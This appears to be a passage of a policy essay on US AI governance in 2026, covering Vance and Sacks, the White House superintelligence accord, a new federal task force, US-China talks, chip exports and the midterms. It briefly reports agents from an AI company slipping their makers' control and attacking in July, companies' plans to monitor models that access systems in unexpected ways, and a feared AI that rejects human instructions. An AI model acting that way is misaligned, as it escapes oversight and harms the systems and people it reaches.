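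Vance's comments to reporters were closer to his Paris speech than to his interview in Rome. He said AI companies begging for regulation seemed to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse", but added that the administration had some concerns and wanted to regulate smartly. According to unnamed sources, he was worried about attacks on local power and water utilities. So he still distrusted the people who gave the warnings, but he accepted at least one of the dangers they described.

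Sacks said at a Politico event that existing laws on fraud and product liability were largely enough for now. He told CBS News that the risks "can be managed", that he wanted to "proceed safely", and that China would race ahead if America paused. His message to Amodei was "If you can't control it, then don't do it."

Taken literally, this rule is stricter than any Anthropic had supported in 2025, because a company that couldn't control its models would have to stop building them. OpenAI had plainly failed to control its agents in July. But Sacks let the companies judge for themselves whether they were in control, and a company is least likely to notice a failure of control it didn't expect.

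### The accord and the task force

Two weeks after those posts, on 29 September, Trump hosted executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the White House, where they signed what he named the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on their models' abilities and behavior, with cyberattacks among the main concerns. El Cronista notes that the accord seems to have no legal force and that Trump had ruled out federal regulation, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

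On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by national intelligence director Jay Clayton. It is to consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vance and Bessent are members, as Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, so the group includes one official who suspects a Trojan horse and another who fears for the banks.

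Trump's announcement gave no details of the group's powers. Its charter is known only from press reports, which Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* summarises. The members have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report to Trump. They are to study biosecurity, the consequences of excessive regulation, and threats to finance, energy and the water supply. Sacks is an outside participant.

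The charter also proposes that they examine whether the law should make AI laboratories tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Trump had cancelled Biden's reporting duty on frontier developers on his first day back in office. That duty was meant to inform the government about models before anything went wrong, while the new one would concern incidents. But the new duty would again give officials information about frontier models that companies might prefer to keep to themselves, and for much the same reason.

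Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "The risk of not being first is high" because falling behind exposes the country to adversaries, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. He may be right about adversaries, but being first doesn't protect the country from an American company's own agents, which attacked in July.

### Beijing and the race

The administration also began to talk to China, which bears on the obstacle Vance had described in Rome. In late September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. He said this had nothing to do with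 competition, and that American laboratories still had to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

None of the written statements released after the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so for now it depends on Bessent's account. The agreement concerns human control of AI and doesn't contradict Kratsios, who had rejected UN governance but left room for cooperation between statesmen.

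Officials also disagreed about the race. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped. Bessent had voiced differences with Lutnick over the chip limits but later played them down. On 16 November, amid a scandal over Huang's affair with a suspected Chinese agent, Commerce limited Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power on restricted chips abroad.

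This weakens the race claim as an argument against safety rules. If a few hundred hours of paperwork would endanger the American lead, selling China 880,000 chips would endanger it far more. Bessent's defence was that the H200 is a second-tier chip and that China had ordered few of them. That is a reasonable argument for selling the chips, but it holds only if the lead can survive some loss, in which case it could also survive the paperwork.

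### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Four days later, in a new episode of *All-In*, Sacks predicted that Democratic legislation would end in "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence", according to Freedom Bunker. He had described the same "Orwellian" danger in 2025, but now he tied it to one party.

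Some Republicans had moved towards regulation before the election. Cruz, who had wanted to freeze state AI laws, was negotiating a bill with the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters, quoted by Freedom Bunker, reported that the negotiators aimed to let the government block the release of models it deemed unsafe, with a right of appeal to federal courts. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, co-sponsored a bill that would let the Homeland Security secretary order AI products shut down. In November he became a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety.

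Cruz may not have changed his mind about everything. He already wanted one national rulebook, which a single federal power over releases would fit, and state laws could still be overridden. But in 2025 Congress was mostly choosing between state rules and none. By late 2026 its members were arguing about which federal rules to write and whether those should override stricter state ones.

The Justice Department similarly added to its old task without dropping it. On 5 November it announced a task force to coordinate its work on AI, including cases against foreign governments and criminals who misuse the technology. Bracewell's legal summary, *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), shows that the group also includes the AI task force announced in January, which came out of Trump's order against state AI laws.

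On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories to set deadlines. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to aim for a first meeting of independent board committees by 31 January. They also agreed to announce a process for internal controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", so that models don't access computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. "Alignment" is safety advocates' term for making an AI system's aims match its makers'. A 23-page White House document on AI from July 2025 had not mentioned loss of control.

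The commitments are still voluntary. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Trump had softened his tone a little. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and said, "we have to watch it."

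### Evidence, politics or security?

The table groups the main steps by reason, and separates reasons officials gave publicly from those known only through unnamed sources or press reports.

| Step | Main reason | Who gave the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Cost and the race | Trump, publicly |
| Draft review order, spring 2026 | Security, after new evidence about hacking | Unnamed sources |
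| Draft scrapped, May 2026 | Sacks's advice to keep regulation light | Unnamed sources |
| Slimmer order, later in 2026 | Security, at the urging of Wiles and Bessent | Unnamed sources |
| Restriction on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Security | Commerce Department, publicly |
| Industry-funded regulator rejected, August 2026 | Fear of concentrated power | Unnamed sources |
| "Hoax" and "conspiracy" posts, September 2026 | The race, and critics' motives | Trump, publicly |
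| Accord, 29 September 2026 | Security, mainly hacking | Public terms |
| Task force, 4 October 2026 | The race, and protecting Americans | Trump, publicly |

Evidence seems to have changed some officials' minds. The evidence about hacking grew much stronger in 2026, and most of the new precautions concern hacking. The evidence that chatbots help beginners make viruses stayed weak, and the DNA screening that the White House had proposed in 2025 made almost no progress. Evidence doesn't fully explain the difference, because screening would be worth having whatever chatbots can do, and slow agencies caused some of the delay. But the administration drafted a review order in private months before the election, which it would have had little reason to do if it cared only about appearances.

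Politics is a better explanation for the autumn. Trump signed the accord three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation set off a public panic, and five weeks before an election. His posts had also dismissed AI more casually in September 2026 than in September 2025, even though the evidence had grown in between with Mythos and Hugging Face. He may have known of the evidence and thought public alarm was the greater danger to the industry. His aides' complaints suggest a simpler explanation, that they hadn't persuaded him.

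Some people publicly changed their position. Ball had written a plan that left companies free to decline testing. In 2026, after he had left government, he and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, argued in The New York Times for compulsory audits of developers' safety claims by independent experts. Inside the government, the Journal's unnamed sources said, officials had grown concerned about how little the administration had done at first to scrutinise the technology.

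Sacks's position is the hardest to determine. In August 2025 he reassured people that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. In a clip that circulated on 1 December 2026, which Freedom Bunker quotes, he said his biggest worry was a company that trains a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, which seemed to him "like a recipe for Frankenstein". The "doomers" had been warning of the same catastrophe, a machine that outgrows its makers' control. But Sacks meant Anthropic, and he presented the danger as a fault in that company's training methods, not as a correction to anything he had said before.
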